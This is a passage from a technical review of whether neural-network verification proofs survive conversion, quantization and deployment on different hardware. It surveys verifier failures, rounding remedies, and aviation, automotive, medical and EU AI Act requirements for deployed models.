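To test existing tools for this weakness, Szász and colleagues altered a small classifier of handwritten digits so that its accuracy was a normal 98.11 percent in some environments and 0.11 percent in others. The accuracy depended on the precision of the arithmetic in some versions and on the order of addition in others.

The order-dependent versions were run in eight environments, each combining one of two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and a batch size of one or ten. With one of the libraries on a GPU, changing only the batch size from one to ten raised one version's accuracy from 0.11 to 98.11 percent.

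They then tried ten configurations of eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, β-CROWN, DeepPoly and DeepZ, on the first 100 test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A configuration succeeded only if it certified none of the images.

| What the bad behaviour depended on | Environments where it appeared | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | one of two precisions | 10 of 10 |
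| Order of addition, easiest case | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, middle case | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest case | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The precision and middle cases are the strongest evidence, because verifiers missed behaviour that occurred. The hardest case never misbehaved in any environment tried, but Szász and colleagues still count it as a failure because developers can seldom list every order that a complex system might use. They attribute the four successes in the middle case to luck, perhaps because those tools used wider intervals.

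These networks were deliberately altered. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) found in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* that someone who can modify a model can also exploit the differences between ordinary GPUs.

### The implementation gap

Most verifiers read an ONNX file. A proof about that file might not hold for the implementation, for several reasons, though researchers usually assume that it does. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the verified network and the running one the "implementation gap".

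The converter may have changed the model, and the file allows the runtime to reorder operations, fuse layers and choose a convolution method. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, PyTorch and Keras let developers set the convolution method, but ONNX Runtime does not.

ONNX also lacks a formal definition of what its operators compute. When Cordeiro and colleagues checked the documentation in 2024, it described convolution in a single sentence, which said that the operator takes an input and a filter and computes the output. Two engineers could follow that description and still implement convolution differently.

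A verifier can also raise a false alarm by reporting an input that breaks the property in exact arithmetic but that the deployed network handles correctly.

The proof also does not cover the app's image-preparation code. Cordeiro and colleagues discuss this as a separate "embedding gap". This gap may well be the larger problem for phone apps, where mistakes in image-preparation code are common.

### Fixing the arithmetic

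One remedy is to make the device always add in a fixed order and have the verifier use the same order. Interval bound propagation is then sound for that device, provided it also uses the device's precision and rounding rules.

A proof that relies on the exact order of a device's arithmetic operations requires detailed knowledge of every kernel, which a chip vendor may not publish. The runtime also has to stop choosing the fastest kernel automatically, and a driver update could invalidate the proof. Making the device use the same order on every run is not enough, because the verifier also needs the order itself.

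Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as an integer with a set number of binary digits after the point. With eight such digits, 0.3 is stored as 77, because 0.3 × 256 = 76.8, which rounds to 77. The stored value is therefore 77/256, or about 0.3008. As with INT8, sums are exact in any order unless they overflow. Products need rounding, but a kernel can add them all first and round once. Two devices then agree if they use the same number of digits and the same rounding rule.

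In *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024), Geyer, Freitag and colleagues studied this approach at Airbus, where the hardware that trains a network is usually very different from the hardware that would run it in an aircraft. Fixed-point circuits are also simpler than floating-point ones. The researchers used FPGAs, configurable chips that let engineers choose the exact number of digits, whereas ordinary CPUs and GPUs support only a few standard sizes.

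Proving that the fixed-point network stays close to the original is harder. The error in each stored number is small and has a known limit, but the limits grow with each layer. On ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers, they became too large to be useful, so Geyer and colleagues chose the number of digits by experiment. This gives test evidence, not a proof.

A proof about the original FP32 network does not carry over to its INT8 version, which has different weights. A developer could verify the INT8 network itself instead of comparing it to the original, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that integer networks need different verification methods from those in mainstream tools.

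### Verifying the program

Software verifiers analyze program code, including its rounding, so they can find errors that a verifier of the mathematical network would miss. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function x / (|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as the input rises, but in FP32, raising the input from 15 to 15.00000286 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994.

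Researchers tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code in C, from single functions to whole networks of up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the correct verdicts in advance, either because they had built the examples to have them or because they had checked by other means, such as exhaustive testing. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict for 11 percent of the examples, an incorrect one for 3 percent, and no verdict for the remaining 86 percent or so.

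The 3 percent is more worrying than it looks, because roughly one in five of the verdicts that the tools did give was wrong. The tools also could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and giving them explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh made no visible difference.

Manino and colleagues report that most of the tools improved dramatically between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark. But whether a proof about C code holds for the deployed network would still depend on the compiler, which may rearrange the arithmetic, and many networks on phones use GPU or NPU kernels that are not written in C.

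### Adding a safety margin

A verifier can also leave enough room for the largest possible rounding error. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, does this with a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how quickly the lead of one label over another can change as the input changes. If the lead is m and the region extends a distance ε from the input, the usual test is m > L × ε. Murray's version is

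m − L × ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

where E₁ is the largest possible effect of rounding at the original input and E₂ is the largest at any input in the region. Suppose that m is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3. The usual test leaves 0.5 to spare. If E₁ and E₂ add up to 0.1, the input still passes, but if they add up to 0.6, the verifier declines to certify it.

The error limits hold for any order of addition, so the verifier does not need to know which one the device uses. It also checks that no number can overflow. The price is that fewer inputs pass. Murray measured this on six models running in FP32:

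| Task | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified with the margin | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

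The last column comes from also running each model in 64-bit arithmetic before release to measure the actual size of the rounding errors. This recovers about half of the loss on CIFAR-10. Network size does not explain the CIFAR-10 loss, since the 62-class EMNIST model has the same architecture and lost only 1.16 points. Murray attributes it to the task, because CIFAR-10's inputs are very large relative to the changes the proof has to cover.

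Certification takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop. In 16-bit floating point, however, the possible rounding errors are so large that no input passes. The method also covers only fully connected networks with simple activation functions such as ReLU. Murray expects it to extend to convolutions, but leaves fused operators, hardware-specific kernels and low-precision accelerators, all common on phones, to future work.

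Murray also describes ERAN, a toolkit that includes DeepPoly and DeepZ, as sound for floating-point execution. This seems to contradict the experiment in which both methods missed bad behaviour. The two sources are probably using different standards. Szász and colleagues require a verifier to cover every order of addition, and they proved that DeepZ's wider intervals do not always do so. A developer choosing a verifier should therefore check which number formats and orders of addition its guarantee covers.

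### If nobody has tampered with the model

For ordinary FP32 models, the practical risk from rounding appears to be small. Murray took three image models trained in the normal way and tested a verifier that ignores rounding in the network. A search found false certificates, but only for regions with a radius between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii for these models, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search found no image that refuted a test image's certificate.

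Murray then altered the models' weights to make rounding errors much larger, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The verifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST images, but the search refuted 24 of those certificates, along with 204 for Fashion MNIST and 370 (7.9 percent) for CIFAR-10. A verifier that ignores rounding cannot distinguish the altered models from the originals. The version with the safety margin certified no images on the altered models at the usual radii.

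A developer who trained a model and controlled every later change therefore has less reason to worry than one who downloaded it from a stranger. But the reassuring result comes from only three small models, and the search could have missed some counterexamples.

It also applies only to FP32. Shin found that INT8 kernels on different devices produced different labels for about 4 percent of inputs, without any tampering. Certified inputs should be less likely to change label than most, because their top label scores well above the others, but none of these experiments measured that.

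All the remedies that rely on error limits also assume that the kernels do their arithmetic correctly. The Qualcomm backend that got a simple subtraction wrong would break that assumption, and no allowance for ordinary rounding would cover the error. Even correct software can depart from the rules that a proof assumes. TensorFlow replaces extremely small FP32 numbers with zero, so Murray ran the models in a simpler CPU program instead and tested that it followed the rules in the proof. A developer who wants to rely on such a proof needs to run the same kind of test on the target.

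## What must be shown about the deployed model in aircraft, cars and medical devices?

Aviation has the most detailed requirements. Developers have to show that the model on the aircraft's own computer keeps the properties they verified after training. Most of these requirements are still guidance or drafts, and they cover only the less critical systems. For cars and medical devices, the requirements come mostly from general software rules. The EU AI Act sets goals for accuracy and robustness but doesn't mention converters or quantization.

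### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw the development of a safety-critical system as a V. The left side represents writing requirements, the bottom represents building the system, and the right side represents testing it against those requirements. A trained model needs two Vs, drawn side by side as a W, because it learns its behaviour from data and must then keep that behaviour when it moves to different hardware.

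In the design V, a team collects data, trains the model, and checks it in the training framework for accuracy, stability, robustness and performance on new data. In the implementation V, engineers turn the finished model into software or hardware for the target and verify it on that target.

A written description of the model links its training to its implementation. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) explains that this description leaves out anything needed only for training, such as the learning rate. The description must be unambiguous because the implementers work from it.

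### What EASA asks of the implemented model

Europe's aviation regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, sets out objectives for this process in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024. The paper covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA says that it is not yet definitive guidance, but may refer to it in individual certification projects. A company that applies for approval should:

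- write requirements for conversion and optimisation, including how far the implemented model's outputs may differ from the trained model's (objective IMP-01)
- identify every change made to the model after training, with the tools and hardware involved, and validate its effect (IMP-04)
- verify that none of these changes has harmed the properties the model is supposed to have (IMP-06)
- assess differences between the training platform and the platform used for verification, such as different mathematical libraries (IMP-07)
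- measure the implemented model's accuracy, stability and robustness, then test it on the target and with the sensors that feed it (IMP-08 to IMP-11)

IMP-07 does not apply if the company verifies all of the model's properties on the target itself.

EASA allows only optimisations that do not affect the model's behaviour; any others must go back to the design V. Its examples of acceptable optimisations include fixed-point arithmetic and the Winograd method for convolutions. Both change the rounding, so "no impact" can only mean no impact beyond the tolerance set under IMP-01, which EASA leaves the company to propose.

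Existing guidance has a larger gap on hardware. According to EASA, it covers FPGAs and custom chips but not the peculiarities of GPUs and other AI accelerators, which will need their own guidance.

Under the EASA concept paper, if a company moves an approved model to a new platform, objectives IMP-01 to IMP-11 apply again, but EASA expects no new data collection or training. If the company updates the training framework, the learning objectives apply again as well, so a new chip can require less repeated work than a new version of PyTorch. A company that buys a model as a library already verified on some target can skip IMP-01 to IMP-05 but must still meet IMP-06 to IMP-11.

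None of these objectives is yet a binding rule. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, and identifies them as NPA 2025-07 in a conference paper of September 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

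EASA also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026, with consultation ending on August 12. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the new issue would extend the paper to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

### ED-324 is still a draft

EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, and SAE International, its American counterpart, are writing the industry standard together. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. EASA expects to use such standards to specify how companies can meet its objectives.

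Publication of ED-324 has been delayed. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) listed the standard as under development. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026. Companies therefore cannot yet claim compliance with a published ED-324. The group plans to publish supporting information and use cases by the end of June 2027.

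Valot and colleagues describe two of the draft's aims for the implemented model. The model's description must define each operator and how the operators fit together, and the implementation must preserve that meaning (semantics preservation). A company that achieves both does not have to repeat all of the design V's verification on the target.

They also note that the draft and EASA's paper both cover only systems whose failure would have "major" or "minor" effects. Aviation grades software from level A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, for those with no effect on safety. Major and minor effects correspond to levels C and D. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that researchers have shown that machine learning is compatible with conventional assurance up to level C in selected applications, and that higher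 levels need additional methods.

### How exact does the copy have to be?

Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), researchers at Airbus and ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, read the draft strictly. In *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, they wrote that the target should reproduce the trained model's execution exactly. Valot and colleagues, including Pagetti, later proposed a looser definition, under which the target may give slightly different answers if it still meets every performance requirement the trained model met.

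They distinguish four levels of detail at which engineers can describe a model. Each includes everything in the level above it.

| Level | What the description specifies | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematics of each operator, on ideal numbers | Number formats and overflow |
| SL1 | Number formats, and what happens when a result is out of range | Order of addition, approximations of functions such as exp |
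| SL2 | The order of every elementary operation and the approximations | Rounding caused by the compiler and processor |
| SL3 | How the operations run on the actual hardware | Nothing: outputs match bit for bit |

Matching at a higher level leaves less difference to account for, but takes more work. At SL3, even the compiler's use of memory matters, because some processors hold intermediate results at higher precision in their registers, and a result changes if the compiler moves it to memory and rounds it.

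For a match below SL3, Valot and colleagues use an error budget. One of their models, which estimates a helicopter's weight, had a mean absolute error of 0.053 after training. Its designers allowed 0.07, which leaves a margin of 0.017. If no prediction changes by more than 0.017 on the target, its mean absolute error there cannot exceed 0.07.

Engineers can therefore verify the target against the trained model's predictions without knowing the true weights. They calculate a limit for each performance measure and apply the strictest one. For a classifier, they move the scores by a trial amount in the worst direction, count the answers that are still correct, and look for the largest amount that keeps accuracy acceptable.

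For the weight estimator, the strictest of eight measures was R², the share of the variation in weight that the model explains. It gave a limit of 0.008. These are the largest changes on 4,288 test samples:

| Number format | Processor | Largest change | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | NXP T1042, an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 16-bit integer | Intel server | 0.0004 | yes |
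| 14-bit integer | Intel server | 0.002 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point | Intel server | 0.003 | yes |
| 12-bit integer | Intel server | 0.02 | no |
| bfloat16 | Intel server | 0.02 | no |
| 10-bit integer | Intel server | 0.03 | no |

The FP32 result is strong evidence for this small model, since the largest change was about 10,000 times smaller than the limit. The other results provide less evidence about deployment, because only FP32 ran on the embedded processor.

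The limit itself seems too generous. If the model's error on one sample is e and the target changes that prediction by d, the squared error becomes

(e + d)² = e² + 2ed + d²

Valot and colleagues calculate the middle term from the model's bias, which is its average signed error. This works if the target shifts every prediction by the same amount. In the worst case, however, each change goes in the same direction as the model's own error, and the mean absolute error must replace the bias. With the published figures, this lowers the limit from 0.008 to about 0.003. FP32 still passes easily, but 16-bit floating point becomes borderline.

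Valot and colleagues describe a proof that covers every input as future work. They also doubt that the design team's test set, which EASA uses in IMP-08, is always suitable for verifying an implementation.

Another weakness is the choice of measures. If accuracy were the only measure, the INT8 classifiers that Shin compared could count as faithful copies even though they produced different labels. A company that needs two computers to agree on individual answers would also have to require that agreement.

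### What ONNX leaves open

Valot and colleagues chose ONNX for their description because many tools support it. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) explains that the ONNX specification defines a graph, a set of data types, and the built-in operators. Valot and colleagues judge that the specification roughly reaches SL0, although some operator definitions lack critical details. It does not reach SL1, because it names the number formats without fully defining what happens when a result is out of range. In INT8, for example, 127 + 1 could stay at 127 or wrap around to −128.

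Max pooling, which keeps the largest number in each small window of an image, shows why the details matter. Gauffriau and colleagues found that Keras and PyTorch add padding at the edges differently. Take a single row, 1, 9, 2, 3, 8, with windows of two numbers:

- Keras's "same" setting adds one blank on the right. The windows are (1, 9), (2, 3) and (8, blank), so the result is 9, 3, 8.
- PyTorch's padding of 1 adds a blank at each end. The windows are (blank, 1), (9, 2) and (3, 8), so the result is 1, 9, 8.

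Both results contain three numbers, so a shape check would pass. A faithful conversion has to add the padding as a separate step before the pooling.

Gauffriau and colleagues preferred another format, NNEF, because its specification is more formal. The ONNX community has responded with a working group, SONNX, which is writing a version of ONNX for safety-related systems that defines each operator precisely. In January 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues called the effort "still embryonic". The group has since produced a conference paper. Precise definitions help only if tools can read them and generate code that follows them.

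Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, call the approach promising but criticise it because few people in machine learning use the format and because rigid operator definitions rule out optimisations for particular chips. The second criticism has merit, since fast kernels depend on the freedom to reorder operations. Valot is also an author of the SONNX paper, so the criticism does not come only from outsiders.

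### One operator on its way into a helicopter

Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so crews make a cautious estimate by adding up the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload. The 2026 model estimates take-off weight from 14 flight measurements, such as speed and engine power, taken twice a second over 25 time steps. Its developers at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA assume it will need level C assurance.

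The model's main operator is an LSTM, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. "Gates", numbers between 0 and 1, control how much of the memory it keeps. Valot and colleagues take this operator from description to code in five steps:

1. They export the trained model to ONNX, which records the LSTM and its weights.
2. They replace the functions inside the LSTM with a "clamp", which turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. The usual gate function, the sigmoid, needs slow exponential calculations, and another function in the original has no upper limit and could cause an overflow.
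3. They draw the new LSTM in Scade, a modelling tool for safety-critical software, and review it against the ONNX description.
4. Scade's code generator writes the C code. Because the generator is qualified, meaning that its makers have supplied evidence that it can be trusted for this use, the developers do not test the generated code in small units.
5. They compile the code for the target and link it with the weights, which they keep in a separate file.

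The second step produces a different model. For an input of 2, a sigmoid gives 0.88 and the clamp gives 1. Valot and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may suffer and propose further training if it does. Later comparisons must therefore use the modified model as the reference, since a target that uses clamps could not reproduce a model that uses sigmoids.

Keeping the weights in a separate file lets the developers retrain the model without changing the code. To make this safe, they limit the magnitude of the weights and use interval bound propagation to show that intermediate results will fit the chosen number formats. The computer also checks the weights file against a checksum when it starts. The file may also need conversion, because some processors store the bytes of a number in the opposite order from the training machines.

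For this model, the developers required the deployed model's outputs to match the trained model's bit for bit, so that they could use the trained model's accuracy results for the deployed one. They ran the deployed model on the test data with nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format, and the outputs matched exactly for eight of them.

The exception was an FP32 version for the T1042, where the compiler had used fused multiply-add, an instruction that calculates x × y + z and rounds once instead of twice. For example, with two significant digits, separate instructions round 1.1 × 1.1 from 1.21 to 1.2, and subtracting 1.2 leaves 0. A fused instruction subtracts 1.2 from the unrounded 1.21 and returns 0.01. The outputs matched after a stricter compiler option turned the instruction off.

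The case shows that exact replication is practical for a small network on a simple processor when engineers control the whole tool chain. It would be much harder on a GPU whose runtime picks kernels by speed. The test set had 2,110 samples, so by the usual calculation up to 0.14 percent of similar inputs could still give a different result. Four of the eight matches used 16-bit integers, which makes sense only if the reference did too. The developers present the work as a starting point for certification.

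### Trust in the tools

Valot and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can be sure a converted model is equivalent to the original without a qualified tool, enough experience of the tool in service, or a review of its output. Machine learning compilers make such a review hard. Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues explain in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) that aviation standards require the final program to be traceable to the model, but TVM applies so many transformations that engineers struggle to trace it.

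A compiler simpler than TVM targets one open-source accelerator, a design that engineers can load onto an FPGA. It saves the result of each stage, so a reviewer can trace the numbers from the network's matrices to the binary files. It has been used to run LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on simulators. That is far from running a modern network on real hardware, but the approach is probably easier to certify than TVM.

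If a system has a limited number of possible inputs, engineers can check them all. Christensen and colleagues do this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, whose inputs they divide into a fixed grid. They run the network at every grid point and store the correct answer in a lookup table wherever the network is wrong, which is at most 3 percent of points. Because the aircraft's computer could round differently from a server, engineers would need to run the check on that computer or make its arithmetic match the server's exactly.

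### Cars

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, is an industry standard, not a law. Its current edition dates from 2018 and was not written for machine learning, but its rules for tools and testing fit the deployment problem quite well.

Developers rate each software tool on whether a fault in it could introduce or hide an error in the vehicle's software, and on how likely they are to prevent or catch that error. This gives a tool confidence level from 1 to 3, and a tool at level 1 needs no qualification. A model converter can introduce errors. If developers check only that the converted model runs, they will miss most models that give wrong outputs, which suggests level 3. If they compare the converted model's outputs with the original's on a wide range of inputs, they can argue for a lower level.

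At levels 2 and 3, developers have to qualify the tool. They can use its record in service, an assessment of how its makers developed it, tests of the tool, or evidence that its makers followed a safety standard. For the most safety-critical functions, ISO 26262 favours the last two at level 3. The evidence applies to a particular version and configuration, so developers have to repeat work if they use a converter that changes every few months.

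The runtime and its kernels run in the car, so they count as part of the product rather than tools. Developers must either write them to the standard or qualify them as existing components.

ISO 26262 lets developers test software on an ordinary computer, but they must analyse how that computer differs from the target and plan extra tests on the target to cover the differences. For software built from a design model, the standard also recommends running the design model and the code on the same inputs and comparing the results. Differential testing applies the same idea to a neural network. If the chip, driver or compiler later changes, developers need to do an impact analysis and run any new tests it shows are necessary.

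ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a publicly available specification rather than a full standard, adds guidance on safety requirements for AI, training and test data, verification, monitoring in service, and the assurance argument that connects them. It also extends tool confidence to the frameworks and tools that developers use to build models. It does not set a general limit on how far a deployed model may differ from the trained one, so a carmaker has to choose and justify its own.

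### Medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they are sold, and the maker may need a new review if a later change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is a legal requirement, but the FDA's guidance on how to meet it is not binding.

*Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device* (2017) is the guidance that deals most directly with platforms, though it predates the current interest in AI. It covers the review route for most moderate-risk devices. Its examples of changes to assess include a different compiler, new drivers or libraries, a new operating system, and support for a new hardware platform. None of these automatically requires a new submission. Whether one is needed depends on the possible effect on patients. A maker who moves a scan classifier to a new chip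 therefore needs evidence about the classifier's results on that chip, even if the model file has not changed.

Makers of AI-enabled devices can also ask for approval of some changes in advance. The FDA finalised its guidance on these predetermined change control plans in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with acceptance criteria
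- an assessment of their benefits and risks

If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. The guidance concentrates on changes to the model, such as retraining. A plan could presumably also cover a quantized version for a named processor, with a limit on how many diagnoses may change, but "support for future hardware" would almost certainly be too vague.

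The FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled device software, issued as a draft in January 2025, recommends that makers describe the model and its development, validate the device's performance for its intended use, and plan to monitor it after release.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain them consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which accuracy measures they used. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings.

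The article does not mention conversion, quantization or testing on the target. But an accuracy figure in the instructions is misleading if the provider measured it on a different implementation, so the duty indirectly covers the deployed model. The required technical documentation must also describe the hardware the system is meant to run on and list relevant software versions.

A later platform change can trigger a new conformity assessment if it is a "substantial modification", meaning that the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Describing a change in advance therefore helps, as it does under the FDA's plans.

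These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws.

In the Act as adopted in 2024, that second group includes medical devices. Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft and cars. The EU is to take the Act's requirements into account in separate aviation and vehicle rules, so EASA's proposed regulations are likely to matter more to an aircraft maker than Article 15.

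### The regimes side by side

| Regime and status | Conversion | Testing on the target | Trust in tools | Later platform change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2: preliminary guidance | Identify each step and validate its effect within a set tolerance | Test the integrated model on the target | Record the tools, with their assumptions and limits | IMP-01 to IMP-11 apply again |
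| ED-324/ARP6983: draft in late October 2026 | Preserve the meaning of an unambiguous description | Verify that the implementation matches the description | Existing avionics software rules, including tool qualification | Show that the new implementation matches the description |
| ISO 26262: industry standard | No specific rule for neural networks | Analyse differences from the test computer and cover them on the target | Confidence level from 1 to 3, with qualification at 2 and 3 | Impact analysis and new tests as needed |
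| ISO/PAS 8800:2024: industry specification | No general limit on differences | Verify and validate the AI system | Extends tool confidence to AI frameworks | Continued assurance in service |
| FDA: binding law on significant changes, non-binding guidance on how to comply | No specific method | Validate the device for its intended use | Assess changes of compiler, driver or library | New submission if the effect could be significant, unless an authorised plan covers it |
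| EU AI Act, Article 15 and related duties: law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not mentioned | Not specified, but the declared accuracy must describe the system | No specific rule | New assessment after a substantial modification |

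## How far can fault taxonomies support a safety argument?

A fault taxonomy can help engineers work out what might go wrong when they move a model to a new chip, but not how likely each fault is or how much harm it would do. It is most useful as a list of specific doubts that a safety argument has to address.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a broad claim, such as "this car detects pedestrians at crossings reliably enough", and divides it into narrower claims that test results or other evidence can support directly. Reviewers then look for reasons a claim could be false even if the evidence is genuine. For example, the engineers may have tested only in daylight. Safety engineers sometimes call these reasons "defeaters". The developer must answer each one with more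 evidence, change the design, or state that the risk remains.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, applies this approach to machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each of which supplies part of the argument: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification of the trained model, and deployment. A full case takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. AMLAS calls for 34 items of evidence, and the case was large even though the system had to work only in very limited conditions.

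The main claim of the deployment stage is that the model still meets its safety requirements once it is part of the real system. The developer supports this in two ways:

- **Integration.** Engineers connect the model to its sensors on the intended hardware, check what they had assumed about that hardware during development, and test the system in realistic scenarios.
- **Operation.** They keep an "erroneous behaviour log" of the wrong inputs and outputs they expect, and show that the system will notice each dangerous one and respond safely.

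They must repeat the stage whenever they deploy an update.

The developer also has to justify the claim that the log covers enough kinds of erroneous behaviour. A taxonomy helps because an engineer who has never heard of a chip ignoring quantization scales is unlikely to list that fault. A taxonomy entry for it can also prompt a question in the hazard analysis, give testers a reason to measure accuracy on the chip early, and provide a fault to inject.

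Fault injection tests whether a system copes with faults introduced on purpose. These tests often concentrate on bad inputs. In *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026), a language model generated 7,950 fault scenarios for an object detector, and an image generator produced matching degraded pictures. A taxonomy would add faults in the deployed software to these tests, such as missing scales or swapped colour channels.

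Under AMLAS, engineers who verify a model on a different computer from the one in the car must show that the test platform represents the real one well enough. This claim is particularly relevant to platform-dependent faults, but Hawkins and colleagues do not develop it further, so each developer has to work out what evidence would be sufficient.

### A pedestrian detector on a new chip

Suppose a carmaker has verified an INT8 pedestrian detector on one computer and wants to move it to a vehicle chip with a neural processor. The camera supplies 30 frames a second. A suitable requirement, from Hawkins and colleagues, is that the detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing in their correct positions when the car is 50 metres away. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car reaches the crossing 3.6 seconds later.

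When a carmaker moves a pedestrian detector to a new chip, the chip might not support one of the detector's operators. Conversion then stops with an error, which is harmless in itself, but the developer's workaround could be dangerous. For example, if the missing operator removes duplicate boxes around the same person, a hand-written replacement might also remove one of two people standing close together. To rule this out, the carmaker needs to record every change to the model's graph, compare the original and changed detectors on the same recorded drives, and rerun the safety tests on the changed version. It remains uncertain how the replacement handles scenes missing from the recordings, such as an unusually dense crowd.

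Wrong input preparation is harder to notice. If the car's software squeezes the whole camera image into a square but the training code cropped it, pedestrians look thinner than the ones the detector learned from. In one of Shin's tests on photographs, changing the resizing and cropping method reduced accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times as much as quantization did. The best evidence is a direct comparison, in which engineers save raw frames from the car's own camera, pass them through both versions of the preparation code, and check that both give the model the same numbers.

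That comparison does not show whether the camera itself produces pictures like those in the training data, particularly at night or in rain. Testing in a simulator may not show this either. Hawkins and colleagues warn that simulators often represent sensor noise poorly, and Borg and colleagues found that their simulated data had especially limited value for negative examples, the scenes where the detector should find nothing. Good simulator results are therefore weak evidence that the car will not brake for a shadow.

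If the chip ignored the quantization scales, as Qualcomm's processor did, the car might not brake for anyone. A short accuracy test on the chip would expose such a complete failure.

A milder version of this fault would be much harder to rule out. If the compiler replaced only some of the scales, the detector might miss two or three more pedestrians in every hundred. A small test could easily overlook this increase or even show a decrease. When Shin evaluated several versions of a classifier on 1,000 images, accuracy averaged 9.77 points higher than on the full set of 50,000, and three of the measured effects of quantization changed sign.

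The fourth fault, a silent fallback to the CPU, may leave the answers almost unchanged but make them late. When Shin ran DETR on the DEEPX processor, the compiler left most of the network's later layers on the host computer's CPU. Each image took about 1.04 seconds, during which a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres.

The problem might be harder to notice with a smaller model. In another of Shin's tests, a classifier fell back to the CPU but still took only about 12 milliseconds per image, well within the 33 milliseconds between frames. It would pass a timing test on an otherwise idle computer, and the delay might appear only when other software needed the CPU. Engineers should therefore configure the runtime to stop with an error if it cannot use the neural processor, confirm which chip ran each operator, and measure the longest delay with all the car's other software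 running.

Even then, rare delays are hard to rule out. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) reports five runs on the CPU of a Jetson board under memory pressure, one of which became consistently slow. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this happens. In three GPU runs under storage stress, the software logged all 100 inferences each time, but the external instrument missed some or all of the timing signals. The carmaker therefore also has to check that its measuring equipment works under load.

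All four faults are malfunctions, which ISO 26262 covers. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a detector whose training data included no pedestrians in carnival costumes. The two problems can look the same on a test drive, but running the recorded frame through the original model and preparation code will usually distinguish them.

### What the counts leave out

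Wrong output makes up about 13 to 16 percent of reported faults. It would be a mistake to use that figure in a safety case as the probability that a detector gives a wrong answer, because nobody recorded how many devices worked or how long they ran.

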